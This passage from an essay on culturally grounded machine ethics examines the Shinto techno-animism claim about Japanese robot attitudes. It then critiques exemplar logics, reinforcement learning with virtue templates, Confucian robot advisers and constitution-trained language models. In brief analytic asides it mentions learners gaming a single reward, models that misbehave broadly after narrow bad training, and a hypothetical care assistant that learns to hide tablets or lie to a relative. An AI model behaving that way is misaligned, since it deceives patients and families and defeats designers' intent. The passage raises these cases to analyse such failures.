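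Star's distinction seems right, though it separates the two theories more sharply than their adherents do in practice. A daughter cannot fill her role well without noticing what her father needs, and *Analects* 11.22 shows Confucius treating two people in the same role quite differently. The theories disagree about which consideration comes first, and Confucians also disagree about this among themselves.

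These counterparts weaken the argument that designers must look outside the West to find contextual, exemplar-based or relational reasoning. They don't make Confucius redundant. A designer who wants the home-care assistant to respond to need can start with Noddings, but the Confucians have thought for longer, and in more detail, about how a daughter might tell her father that he is wrong without humiliating him.

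## Japanese robots and Shinto: a cultural explanation put to the test

Surveys can show that people in two countries answer differently, but explaining why takes further evidence. One popular cultural explanation is techno-animism, the claim that Japanese people accept robots because Shinto or animist beliefs attribute spirits to objects. Shinto is the Japanese practice of honouring *kami*, gods or spirits that may live in the sun, a mountain or a tree. Researchers have tested several parts of the claim, so it is a good test of whether a tradition explains how people treat machines.

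### Why Japan is supposed to love robots

In the MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, Joi Ito, the lab's former director, recalls a talk from the late 1980s in which a Japanese professor argued that Shinto does not treat humans as special, because it holds that spirits also live in rocks, tools and homes. The professor contrasted the Luddites, who smashed the looms that were taking their jobs, with a Japanese factory robot that had a cap and a name and that the workers saw as a colleague. Ito largely agrees, but he also suspects that the West's history of slavery left powerful people afraid of an uprising by whatever serves them.

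*Animism, Rinri, Modernization; the Base of Japanese Robotics*, a paper by the anthropologist Naho Kitano that Wright (2021) summarised, gives the claim in more detail. She says that the Japanese first found spirits in nature and later in artificial objects too. Owners used to write their name on a tool with the date of its first use, when they believed contact with a person gave it its spirit. People still take broken tools to a temple for burning. In 2005 the company Tmsuk took its robot Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for its success.

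Some Japanese roboticists say much the same, as the philosopher Makoto Kureha (2021) shows in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"). Minoru Asada, for example, writes that people who sense a soul in a desk or a cup can easily accept that a robot has a heart. Proponents often draw policy conclusions from this outlook. Kitano thinks it has helped Japan develop, accept and write guidelines for social robots. The anthropologist Takuji Okuno, who popularised the term "techno-animism", called it the sensibility that would open up the century of the information revolution. On this view, Japan is specially suited to living with robots, and other countries might learn from it.

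Kureha divides the position into an observation (the Japanese treat artificial objects differently from the way Westerners do), an explanation (they do so because of old religious ideas about nature) and a recommendation (their attitude suits the society to come). He also points out that the observation combines two different attitudes, believing that a thing has a soul and being friendly to it. A man who hits his television for misbehaving treats it as alive without being friendly to it, and in old Japanese stories tools that acquire a spirit after long use may put a curse on people.

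### Souls, friendliness and "robot mania"

The evidence about souls partly supports defenders of the cultural explanation. In a 1999 study, Yamagata asked students whether living and non-living things have life or a spirit, and students in Japan were more likely to say yes than students in Britain and Ireland. Takahashi found a similar difference between Japanese and American students in 2020. Both studies asked about conscious beliefs. People in many cultures automatically react to moving shapes on a screen as if they were alive, even though they don't believe the shapes are.

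The evidence about friendliness is much less favourable. Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005), in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, used a questionnaire about negative attitudes and found that Japanese participants worried significantly more than others about the effect of robots on society. The researchers suggested that people who see more robots also know more about what robots can't do. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, extended the comparison online to China, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype implies, and the Americans were the most positive.

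Other comparisons that Kureha reviews had similar results. In 2008 Nomura and colleagues found that Korean and American students had both good and bad images of robots, while Japanese students had no strong image of either kind. In 2014 Haring and colleagues found that Japanese and European students were about equally positive about robots. The Japanese students did like humanoid robots more, and a comparison with Britain found the same. But a belief that objects in general have spirits would not explain a preference for human-shaped robots. In another study, Americans felt more comfortable with humanoids than Japanese people did.

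The best evidence that Japanese people are friendlier towards robots comes from Karl MacDorman and colleagues, who asked in 2009 whether Japan really has "robot mania". They compared university staff in Japan and the United States. The Japanese staff were more positive about robots on a questionnaire, but the two groups did not differ on an implicit association test, which compares how quickly people sort words or pictures when robots share a response key with pleasant things and when they share one with unpleasant things. Two experiments with a total of 669 Japanese and Dutch people found the same pattern, in which the groups differed in what they said about robots but not in how fast they sorted.

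MacDorman and colleagues suggest that participants may have wanted to seem fonder of robots than they were. If so, the questionnaire partly measured what people in Japan think they ought to say, and they may think so because they often hear that the Japanese love robots. But the participants were university staff, who don't represent either country, and psychologists dispute what implicit tests measure. The result is a reason to distrust the questionnaire, but it doesn't show that the Japanese answers were insincere.

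Belief in souls could also be more common in Japan and still make little difference to how people feel about robots. Suppose that 60% of people in Japan and 30% in Britain think objects can have souls, and that this belief raises a person's liking for robots by *b* points on a scale of 100. If the countries are otherwise alike, the gap between their average scores will be

(0.6 − 0.3) × *b*.

If *b* is 10, the gap is only 3 points, which a survey of a few hundred people could easily miss. The surveys are therefore stronger evidence against a large effect of belief than against a small one. To estimate *b*, researchers would have to ask the same people about souls and robots, then compare believers with non-believers within each country. Comparing national averages can't provide this estimate, even when the averages differ.

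### Blame for a robot that does nothing

People's attitudes to robots may not reliably predict how they judge a robot's conduct. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, therefore compared moral judgements in Japan and the United States. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, describe the kind of story that such experiments use, a trolley problem set in a mine. Participants read about either a repairman or a robot deciding whether to sacrifice one miner to save a group. Earlier American studies had found that people blame a robot more than a human for letting the group die, and Komatsu and colleagues found the same pattern in Japan.

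The two groups differed somewhat in how willing they were to treat robots as moral agents and in what they thought a robot should do. To use these differences as support, techno-animists would have to show that animist belief produced them. They would also have to say in advance what their theory implies about blame, because someone who thinks the robot has a soul might blame it more because it should have known better, or less because it faced a terrible choice. The parallel pattern is therefore not evidence against belief in souls, but it does count against the broader idea that people in the two countries judge robots in fundamentally different ways.

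People within one sample can also disagree about whether it makes sense to blame a robot. When Starr and colleagues had 370 people read about a robot that advised the repairman, 38.9% rejected the idea that the robot could meaningfully be blamed.

### A recent story about an ancient belief

Defenders also claim that the attitude is old. Kureha traces their argument to 1973, when the ethnologist Tadao Umesao told a congress of industrial designers in Kyoto that the gods had begun to live in machines. His evidence was that people hung New Year decorations on their cars and offered rice cakes to their televisions. Okuno's essay naming techno-animism followed in 1983. Kitano relies on Mitsukuni Yoshida, a historian of science whose 1985 book on the subject was published by the carmaker Mazda.

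The version of Shinto in this account is also fairly recent. Japan has had no state religion since its post-war constitution, though Ito calls Shinto its official national religion. In *Robot Companions*, the anthropologist Fabio Gygi objects that scholars know very little about early Shinto, so writers can project almost anything on to it. From the 1970s to the 1990s, a group of Japanese intellectuals described Shinto as a peaceful religion of nature. One of them, Takeshi Umehara, traced it back to the Jōmon period, which ended more than two thousand years ago. Inken Prohl, who studied this group, thinks it highly improbable that the ancient Japanese had a belief system one could usefully call animistic, given how much religion in Japan has changed and varied by region.

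Japan's supposed harmony with nature is doubtful as well. The historian Conrad Totman found that the Japanese twice cut down their forests to the point of crisis before industrialising. Kureha reports Totman's conclusion that the government and the villages later saved the forests by planting trees and limiting felling, for practical reasons rather than from love of nature.

Companies and officials had reasons to repeat the story. The anthropologist Hirofumi Katsuno, whom Gygi quotes, argues that government and industry present humanoid robots as an authentic Japanese tradition to brand the country as the home of future robotics. Foreign commentators helped, although their descriptions changed: in the 1980s they often compared the Japanese themselves to obedient, rule-bound robots, and thirty years later they described them as friendly animists. Such a quick reversal is hard to explain by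 a belief that supposedly stayed the same throughout.

Scholars sometimes overstated the role of Shinto. Two of them used a robot priest at a cemetery in Yokohama as an example of Shinto thinking about machines, although a magazine had introduced it as a "Buddhist Monk Machine". The people behind the robot told a visiting reporter that it never forgets an anniversary and performs the service free.

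The naming of factory robots also has a simpler explanation. Kureha cites the roboticist Shin Nakayama, who says Japanese workers did not fear losing their jobs to robots partly because they had lifetime employment. Workers who expect to keep their jobs have less reason to resist robots, whatever they believe about robots' souls. Factories also held ceremonies to consecrate robots in the early 1980s, but stopped as robots became numerous. This suggests that novelty mattered more than doctrine, since the hundredth robot should have as much spirit as the first.

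### The robot dogs at the temple

AIBO, a robot dog that Sony released in 1999, seems to be better evidence for techno-animism. The first 5,000 in Japan sold out in twenty minutes, and some owners later brought their robots to a temple for a funeral. But Sony's own staff, including the European researcher Frédéric Kaplan, helped to connect AIBO with Shinto ideas.

The funerals are Buddhist. White and Katsuno's *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* describes one in 2018, at which the priest Bungen Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra before 109 AIBO robot dogs on a white altar. The services also had a practical origin. Sony stopped making AIBO in 2006 and later stopped repairing it, leaving many owners distraught. A former employee set up a repair firm that needed spare parts, and he asked Ōi to help owners part with dogs that were beyond repair. After the service, the firm's staff, who outnumbered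 the owners, packed up the robots to use as "organ donors". Both he and Ōi deny that the ceremony is about money.

Sony's engineers had also worked hard to make AIBO seem alive, designing it to develop in four stages from infancy to adulthood and to answer its owner rudely now and then. The anthropologist Akinori Kubo, whose fieldwork Gygi retells, saw an AIBO push its head through a paper screen at an owners' meeting. An engineer would have blamed a faulty sensor, but the owner, who ran to free the dog, blamed its mischievous character. Some AIBOs failed to respond to voices of a certain pitch, which made them seem to dislike particular people. Gygi concludes that a robot often seems most like a person when it disobeys.

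None of this requires the owner to be Japanese. Ito himself mentions an American officer who stopped a test of a legged mine-clearing robot because he thought the test was inhumane, a reaction that presumably did not come from Shinto.

### A real practice without an ancient cause

Defenders of the cultural explanation can fairly reply that some of the practice predates robots. People in Japan have held memorial services for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603, and they also hold them for certain dolls. An AIBO owner therefore had an existing ceremony to adapt, which an owner in Ohio would not have had. Custom can plausibly explain why the mourning took place in a temple, but it doesn't follow that custom made the owners fond of their robot dogs.

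The influence may even run the other way, from robots to religious belief. Ōi told White and Katsuno that he had never understood the Buddhist teaching that mountains, rivers and grasses all have the Buddha-nature until AIBO let him feel it. For his services he wrote a new prayer that mentions Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the prayer he also credits the Japanese with a special sensibility that can save civilisation. This is a sweeping claim from someone inside the tradition, but his own experience suggests a more ordinary explanation. White and Katsuno argue that people learn to sense life in a robot by playing with it and caring for it, and that companies design their products to encourage this.

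Gray (2026), in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, found a similar mixture during fieldwork in 2025. A scheme called Robot Friendly gives shops a blue sticker if they welcome customers who bring a robot. Its ambassador, an older man in Tokyo, lives with a furry companion robot called Sakura. He had worried whether he could go on loving it, but grew attached to it over time. He thinks Japanese people may be more ready than others to count a robot as family, and mentions Doraemon, the robot cat of Japanese cartoons. He also says that a computer created Sakura's heart.

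Gray treats such references to Shinto, Buddhism and cartoons as a "cultural vocabulary" that people use to explain and justify what they do. A shopkeeper may find it easier to welcome a robot if this vocabulary gives him a familiar way to describe it. But Gray spoke mainly to people who build robots or already live with them. Their explanations can't show how common the attitude is, or that it would disappear without Shinto.

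### What the policy leaves out

The claim that the Japanese naturally prefer robots affects people because it lets officials present decisions about immigration as facts about culture. In 2012 Shinzō Abe promised 2.39 billion yen, about $21 million, for robots to help with nursing care. Gygi connects this with opposition to immigration, because such robots could replace the mostly Filipino nurses who look after many elderly people. The city of Nanto entered a robot seal called Paro in the family register, with its Japanese inventor as its father. Kureha points out that foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades can't be entered in the register unless they become citizens.

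The evidence therefore gives little support to the causal part of the essentialist account, that Shinto leads Japanese people to welcome robots. It is doubtful that they do welcome robots, and jobs, novelty, design and marketing explain much of whatever friendliness there is. This is only one case, and a tradition might still explain something narrower, such as how people say goodbye to a machine.

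The surveys measure public attitudes, so they also can't show whether Shinto or Buddhist thinkers are right about objects. Someone might argue that people should part with a tool respectfully because of what it has done for them. The manufacturer of a home-care assistant could learn from that argument without assuming anything about how Japanese people think. An old man who has talked to his assistant every day for six years may grieve when the company stops repairing it, and the company could plan for that whether he lives in Copenhagen or Osaka.

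## Exemplars, cases and roles in working machines

Philosophers who recommend exemplars, context or roles rarely write programs, and most programmers who build artificial moral agents use rules or rewards. A few researchers have tried to build the alternatives. Engineers can learn from their attempts how much of each kind of reasoning a program can capture, and whether calling the result Confucian makes any difference.

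### Zagzebski's exemplars in a formal logic

Linda Zagzebski, whose theory Olberding adapted to the *Analects*, thinks people learn what "honest" means from particular honest people rather than from a definition. They recognise these people by admiring them, then study them to find out what makes them admirable, and sometimes decide that one of them didn't deserve their admiration.

In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) turned a simplified version of this theory into formal logic. They wanted to make virtue ethics as precise as other researchers had already made rule-based and consequentialist theories, but they don't argue that it is better than its rivals. They suspect that people would find a machine with stable traits easier to understand.

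Their definitions begin with numbers. Every state of the world has a value at each moment, positive if it is good and negative if it is bad. The value *V* of an action is the sum, over each later moment up to a chosen horizon, of

(value of the states it starts) − (value of the states it ends).

The rest follows in four steps:

- *a* admires what *b* did if *a* is pleased by it and believes that *b* is someone else, that *b* has already done it, and that *V* > 0.
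- *b* is an exemplar for *a* if *a* has admired *b*'s actions at least *n* times.
- *b* has the trait (*S*, *A*) if *b* has done *A* in at least *m* situations, and *S* is what those situations have in common.
- *a* learns (*S*, *A*) if *a* believes that an exemplar has it. From then on, *a* does *A* whenever *S* holds.

Govindarajulu and colleagues treat "pleased" as a yes-or-no condition and leave it undefined. To find what several situations have in common, they suggest anti-unification, which keeps the parts that match and replaces the parts that differ with a variable. For example, "Jill likes Jack" and "Jill likes Jim" become "Jill likes *x*".

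The researchers tested the definitions on a small imaginary market. A seller with one new item and one old item describes both accurately while another agent watches. The watching agent learns a kind of honesty from this and describes a third item truthfully when asked. The program ran in 3.6 seconds. But the researchers had specified that the watching agent regarded the seller as an exemplar, so they tested how an agent learns from an exemplar, not how it finds one.

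The honesty the agent learned is also conditional. It reports what it believes about an item if it also believes that *V* > 0 for reporting it. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, works through a similar market by hand. There the learner always reports the item's true state, which most people buying a second-hand car would prefer.

### The district nurse's case notes

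Suppose the home-care assistant has the admired district nurse's case notes, and *n* and *m* are both 2. In one note, a clear-headed man had stopped his cholesterol tablets and his son asked about them. The nurse sat with the man until he agreed to ring his son himself. In another, she did the same for a clear-headed woman who had stopped her painkillers and whose sister had asked about them.

To decide whether to admire the first visit, the assistant needs values. Say that the son's knowing was worth 5 a day, the quarrel that followed cost 2 a day, and the father had lost some privacy worth 1 a day. Over ten days,

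*V* = (5 − 2 − 1) × 10 = 20,

so the assistant admires what she did. If the second visit also comes out positive, she is an exemplar. The assistant then compares the notes and learns that when a clear-headed patient has stopped a drug and a relative asks about it, one sits with the patient until he or she tells the relative. That is sensible advice for the old man, provided his mind is clear and the drug is for cholesterol.

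However, what the assistant learns depends heavily on what the nurse happened to write down. If she never mentioned that her patients were clear-headed, the assistant will do the same with a confused man who might have a seizure tonight. If both visits were on a Tuesday and the notes record it, the assistant will learn to treat the day as relevant. Olberding's small boy, who admired his mother's calm when she dropped a glass, knew that the glass was irrelevant. A programmer can remove the days of the week by hand, but she is then deciding which features are relevant, which the machine was supposed to learn from the nurse's example.

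The earlier paper defined admiration more strictly, requiring that the action not start any bad state at all. Under that definition, the quarrel would have disqualified the nurse, and the assistant could hardly have admired anyone who breaks bad news to a family. Dropping the requirement solves this problem, but the assistant can now admire Metz's doctor, who kills a healthy person for her organs, if the good outcomes outweigh the bad.

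### A popular carer who hides tablets

Suppose the manufacturer supplies the notes of a different carer. He cheers his patients up by singing with them, and the assistant admires this twice. He also crushes tablets into their yoghurt without telling them. Under the fourth definition, the assistant copies any trait it believes an exemplar has, whether or not it ever admired that trait. It will therefore start hiding the old man's tablets in his yoghurt, even though it admired only the carer's singing.

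People also pick up bad habits from those they like. Olberding's remedy was to compare a doubtful exemplar with better ones, but the logic doesn't require the learner to do this. Govindarajulu and colleagues do define a virtuous person as someone whom at least *n* agents regard as an exemplar. This would rule out a carer whom only one machine admired, but not Confucius's "village worthy", whose whole neighbourhood thinks well of him.

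An obvious fix is to let the assistant copy only those habits it has admired in themselves. It must then calculate *V* for hiding the drug in the yoghurt. The old man takes the drug, he never finds out and nobody quarrels, so *V* will be positive unless the programmer has assigned a large negative value to deceiving him. If she has, the assistant avoids deceiving him because of the value she assigned, and the exemplar contributes only a way to generalise from two or three cases.

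Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge leaving open where the values come from. They also complain that nobody has shown how the philosopher Thomas Hurka's formal account of virtue differs from consequentialism. The same complaint applies to their own account, because the machine admires only what it already believes to have good results. If Harris is right that early Confucians gave exemplary people an authority that did not derive from an outside standard, this logic leaves out the most distinctive part of the Confucians' view.

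The definition of a trait has a smaller fault, which is that it allows one person to have opposing traits. A nurse who told the truth to five hundred families and lied to two has both traits, because she has done each thing at least twice. A machine that learned both could not act on them together. The earlier paper avoided this by requiring that the person do *A* in a large fraction of the situations.

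None of the definitions depends on a particular tradition. Govindarajulu and colleagues cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who finds exemplary people at the centre of Confucian, Aristotelian and Buddhist ethics, and the program would treat a *junzi*, a wise Athenian and a monk the same way. A manufacturer could still call its assistant Confucian if the assistant had learned from records of people whom Confucians admire. The label would then describe the data, and a customer could check whether it was accurate.

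### Comparing cases and weighing theories

In the 1990s, Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built Truth-Teller, a program that compared two moral dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and listed the reasons they shared and the reasons that differed. McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, took a new dilemma in engineering and retrieved relevant parts of a professional code and past decisions by an engineering society's ethics board. Neither program decided what to do, because McLaren wanted people to make that decision.

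Truth-Teller would have suited the old man's case quite well. It could have compared him with an earlier patient and listed what they shared, a request for secrecy, and how they differed, since only one was confused. Mencius, standing by the river, noticed for himself that only a hand would save the woman, but these programs needed a person to notice the relevant facts of each case first and describe them in terms the computer could process.

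Other researchers collect people's verdicts on cases as a guide for robots. For *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked ordinary adults what they thought was right when a robot sorts pills with an older adult or plays a game with a child. They also asked ethics experts to apply formal frameworks, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, care ethics and virtue ethics. Where the older adult and the child were both performing badly, the ordinary adults and the experts applying most of the frameworks were wary of deceiving the older adult, whose task carried the higher risk. A designer would have gained little in that case by deliberating over which theory to adopt, though two scenarios are too few to show how often this happens.

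Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, keep the general theories but let the context change how much weight the machine gives each one. They object that researchers usually learn people's moral preferences from bare scenarios, such as those in the Moral Machine experiment, and then apply the results to much messier situations. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can deal with only one of two fires, one in a room containing insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade lasts, and the other in a room with an unconscious patient.

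Suppose that 60% of people favour a utilitarian judgement and 40% favour a rule to help whoever is in immediate danger. The robot has little time or computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the utilitarian weight for the left-hand room by 0.1. After rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, this weight is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.46, or about 0.13.

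The rule gets the remaining 0.87. The robot then scores each room by the weighted average of its scores under the two theories, and saves the patient. With the assumed scores, though, it would have done so anyway, because the patient's room scores 1.2 and the insulin 0.6 before any adjustment.

The method can also lead the robot to reject an action that every theory prefers. In another version, two forms of utilitarianism both favour the left-hand room, one by 1 to 0 and the other by 4 to 3. Because the weights differ between the rooms, the totals are

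left: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

right: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61,

and the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil defend this as a variant of Simpson's paradox. In the best-known example, a university's departments each admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, because more women applied to the departments that were hard to enter.

The comparison seems too generous, because no renumbering could change which students the university admitted, whereas renumbering can change what the robot chooses. If we add 3 to both of the first theory's scores, they still favour the left-hand room by the same margin, but the totals become 4 for left and 3 for right, and the robot's choice changes. That choice therefore depends on where the designer happened to put zero.

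Szabo and Modgil identify good reasons for trusting a theory less. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park should count for less when an ambulance has to collect someone, because whoever wrote the rule had not thought of ambulances. Mencius could have agreed, but their robot still follows a general formula, and someone has to supply the 0.1. If the home-care assistant didn't know what the old man's tablets were for, it would trust its welfare calculation less and fall back on keeping his secret, whereas a good nurse would look up the drug.

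### Robots that give Confucian advice

Researchers have tested role-based reasoning on people under the label "Confucian". In *Confucian robot ethics*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) proposed a role-based approach to address the philosophical and computational problems of "rule-based" Western theories. With several colleagues, they then studied whether people behave better when a robot gives them advice in terms of roles.

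In *Robots as Moral Advisors*, Kim, Wen and colleagues gave people a chance to earn extra money by cheating and had a robot encourage honesty with deontological, virtue-ethical or Confucian role-based advice. In *Investigating Robot Moral Advice to Deter Cheating Behavior* (2021), they used the same three kinds of advice in a die-rolling game, this time comparing a robot adviser with a human one. Participants watched a video of a person or a NAO, a small humanoid robot, who gave one piece of advice or none. The deontological adviser called cheating for a bigger bonus "morally wrong behavior", and the virtue-ethical adviser warned that it "will make you a cheater". The Confucian adviser appealed to what "a good MTurk community member" would not do (MTurk is Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs).

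The Confucian advice reduced cheating when a human gave it. But across three studies with 1,693 participants in total, the researchers found no evidence that a robot's moral advice deterred people from cheating, whichever theory it came from.

Role advice did better in a laboratory experiment about generosity. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) had university students do a task to earn lottery tickets. A robot then told them about a charity event for students at their university and encouraged them to donate their tickets. Students donated more after advice in Confucian role terms than after deontological advice. Those who felt closer to their fellow students gave less after the deontological advice, perhaps because they disliked being told they had a duty to people they already cared about.

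The two tasks differ in too many ways to show why role advice worked in one and not the other. The students met the robot in person, and the recipients belonged to the community where the students lived. An online worker may never have met another member of the "MTurk community". Confucian roles such as daughter or friend depend on a shared life, so the role used in the cheating experiment was a rather weak test of this approach.

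It is also unclear whether anything Confucian affected the behaviour. A football coach or a trade-union official might also say "A good member of this community would not cheat", and participants could respond to it without having heard of Confucius. To find out whether the source of the idea matters, researchers would need a further condition with an ordinary appeal to group loyalty. If that worked equally well, they could use the original sentence without calling it Confucian.

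A closer test of Confucian ideas would involve practice, because Confucians expect people to improve through repeated conduct rather than a single remark. *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares role-based and rule-based language as ways to encourage people to meet the expectations of a role. The results suggest that role-based language may work better if people also do a reflection exercise, and that a chance to practise afterwards may help them grow into the role. This fits the Confucian account of ritual, but also most other accounts of how people learn skills.

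The robot may have failed in the die-rolling game because it was a robot. In the mine dilemma that Starr and colleagues used, participants rated human advisers 4.5 out of 7 on average for moral trustworthiness and robots 3.7. When the adviser recommended doing nothing, so that four miners would die instead of one, participants blamed the robot more (5.3 out of 10) than the human (3.4). These averages exclude the many participants who thought that a robot can't be blamed at all. Even if a designer perfects the wording of an assistant's advice, the old man may therefore ignore it because it comes from a machine.

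### What people expect of a carer or a tutor

Roles can also enter a machine through a description of what people already expect. Suppose a lonely user tells a chatbot that he has nobody to talk to, and it replies that it can't discuss his personal life. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, point out that this would be an alarming failure in a mental-health app but a reasonable limit in a mathematics tutor. To explain such judgements, they distinguish four functions that a relationship can serve:

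| Function | What the partners do |
|---|---|
| Care | Help each other according to need, without expecting repayment |
| Transaction | Exchange benefits on fair terms |
| Hierarchy | Coordinate when one has authority over the other |
| Mating | Find and keep a sexual partner |

People expect each kind of relationship to serve some of these functions and to avoid others. A parent owes care to a young child and has authority over her. Friends owe each other care but usually avoid keeping track of favours. In US surveys, members of the group found that these expectations predicted moral judgements better than how closely two people were related or how close they felt did.

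The model clarifies why the home-care assistant's role is so hard to define. The old man may expect care from it, as from a friend. But his daughter has bought a service from a company, which is a transaction, and she may think paying for it gives her authority over what the assistant does. Earp and colleagues call such relationships "layered", because the company is involved in every conversation the old man has with the machine. If the company gains from keeping him talking, it has a reason to make the assistant seem more of a friend than it can be.

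This describes people's expectations, and Earp and colleagues say it doesn't show whether those expectations are right. If most people expect daughters to give orders to frail fathers, the model will show a norm of hierarchy. Earp and colleagues add ordinary assumptions about benefit and harm to make their recommendations. A Confucian asks for more, because she thinks a proper understanding of a role shows what its holder ought to do and can show that the holder is failing in it.

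The model accounts for culture more carefully than most proposals that appeal to a tradition. Earp and colleagues suppose that every society needs the four functions, because people everywhere have to share resources and follow leaders. They expect societies to differ over which relationships should serve which function, how strongly, and what counts as serving it. They also allow for individual differences within a society. Respect for a superior may be common everywhere, while the gestures that express it vary and change over time. Their assumption that the functions are universal still needs evidence, and the surveys that tested the model's predictions were American.

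### Virtue as a habit with a price

Reinforcement learning offers another way to give a machine a character. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and gradually learns the behaviour that earns the most reward. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) object that a single reward hides conflicts between values and encourages learners to find ways of earning it without doing what was intended, as Gans discovered when he rewarded his daughter with sweets. They also think that fixed rules fail in ambiguous situations. They want machines whose good habits persist when the incentives or the people around them change. The paper proposes a research plan and reports no new experiments.

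Part of the plan is for the machine to learn from openly imperfect exemplars, such as human demonstrators or simple teaching programs with little more than a rule against clear harm. The machine is then supposed to refine what it has learned by interacting with others. This is more realistic than waiting for a sage, but Ghasemi and Crowley don't explain how a machine would tell which of the demonstrator's habits needed refining, so the case of the popular carer with the yoghurt is still a problem.

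They also propose scoring each virtue separately, so that designers can see when making a machine more honest makes it less kind. Someone must still choose between a slightly more honest machine and a slightly kinder one.

Another part builds on a method that other researchers had already tried. The designer writes down a template of how often a virtuous agent would take each action, and the machine maximises

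expected reward − *λ* × (distance from the template),

where the distance is the average squared difference between the machine's probabilities and the template's. In a simple game inspired by *Papers, Please*, in which the player is a border inspector, the program chose the honest action more often as *λ* increased.

A small example shows what kind of honesty this produces. Suppose that the assistant earns a reward of *r* from a satisfied customer if it tells the daughter at once, and nothing if it speaks to the old man first. The template says to speak to him first 90% of the time. If *p* is the probability that the assistant does so, it maximises

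*r*(1 − *p*) − *λ*(*p* − 0.9)²,

which is highest when *p* = 0.9 − *r*/(2*λ*), as long as that is not below zero. With *λ* = 5 and *r* = 1, the assistant speaks to the old man first 80% of the time. If the company raises the reward to 4, this falls to 50%. Ghasemi and Crowley say that virtuous behaviour persists when incentives change, but a machine trained afresh on the new reward would be less considerate because someone had offered it more. A larger *λ* makes the habit more expensive to break, at the cost of learning less from the reward. They recognise this trade-off, and they also ask whether reinforcement learning can ever avoid turning ethics into a single number.

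They then look beyond the usual three Western theories. They take role-dependent duties and an interest in repairing relationships from Confucian *ren*, and a preference for small, reversible interventions from the Daoist idea of *wu-wei*, or non-coercive action. What they call Persian ethics supplies lasting dispositions such as truthfulness, generosity and restraint, and a test of whether actions serve the public good. They warn that these ideas are "not universal primitives", since communities interpret them differently, and want designers to state which values a test assumes.

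The warning is welcome, but each tradition gets only a sentence or so. Two of the three "Persian" terms, *akhlaq* (character) and *adab* (good manners), are Arabic words that Muslims in many countries use, and the third, *maqasid*, refers to the aims of Islamic law. AI researchers also developed penalties for large or irreversible side effects without drawing on Daoism, so a programmer could delete "*wu-wei*" from the plan and the penalty would remain. For the term to affect the design, she would have to find something in the Daoist texts that the usual penalty misses. She might start with the story of Chaos, who died because his grateful guests drilled holes in him, and ask how a machine could detect that its help was unwelcome before the damage was done.

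### A character learned from a few hundred answers

Language models also learn from examples, and a recent experiment bears indirectly on exemplars. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that attempted any request and gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful ones. They wrote four sets of principles, called constitutions. Three were based on consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, and the fourth described an agent that defers to humans. A larger model rewrote answers to fit each constitution, and the researchers trained copies of the small model on the rewritten answers.

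Some copies were trained on 500 safety answers about only one subject, either harassment or illegal acts. These copies also became much safer on other subjects, and even the worst of them gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original. They also tended to adopt the outlook of their constitution. For example, training on consequentialist answers made a model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with Kantian ones, although none of the examples included a question about either theory.

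The good answers come from written principles, which makes the method closer to a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up design. It isn't learning from exemplars in Zagzebski's sense, because the model never admires anyone. The result for virtue ethics is the least informative, because the original model already agreed with statements about honesty and compassion.

But the experiment makes a badly chosen exemplar more worrying. Del Pinal and colleagues took their idea from earlier studies in which models trained on narrow bad examples went on to misbehave in many other ways. In the logic of Govindarajulu and colleagues, an assistant that copied the popular carer would learn to hide tablets in yoghurt and nothing worse, whereas a language model trained on his notes might also learn to lie to the daughter.

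The theory labels did correspond to a real difference in this experiment, since models given different constitutions gave different answers. However, all four constitutions drew on European philosophy, and the researchers measured the models' outlook by asking whether they endorsed statements, which may not match how they act. For example, a model may agree that it should always consult a father before his daughter, but still tell the daughter everything when she asks.

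## What language models do with a named tradition

A designer can also change a language model's behaviour without training it, by putting an instruction such as "Answer as a Confucian would" before every request. But a researcher who wants to measure or improve the answers must first decide what counts as a Confucian answer, and usually settles on a short list of values or a questionnaire that a computer can score. Researchers tend to essentialise the tradition at this step, because they then use the list or score to represent all of it.

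### Confucianism as four values

A language model told to respect several values in one answer often ignores some of them. *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a program that searches for a better-worded instruction without changing the model. The researchers tested the program on five sets of values, including "Confucianism". They represented Confucianism by four of the ten values in Schwartz's scheme: benevolence, conformity, tradition and security.

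The program looks for the instruction that maximises a quantity called total correlation. Let *x* be the user's request, *y* the answer, *v*₁ to *v*₄ the four values and *V* all four together. *I*(*v*; *y* | *x*) measures how much the answer reveals about a value, given the request. The quantity is

*I*(*v*₁; *y* | *x*) + *I*(*v*₂; *y* | *x*) + *I*(*v*₃; *y* | *x*) + *I*(*v*₄; *y* | *x*) − *I*(*V*; *y* | *x*).

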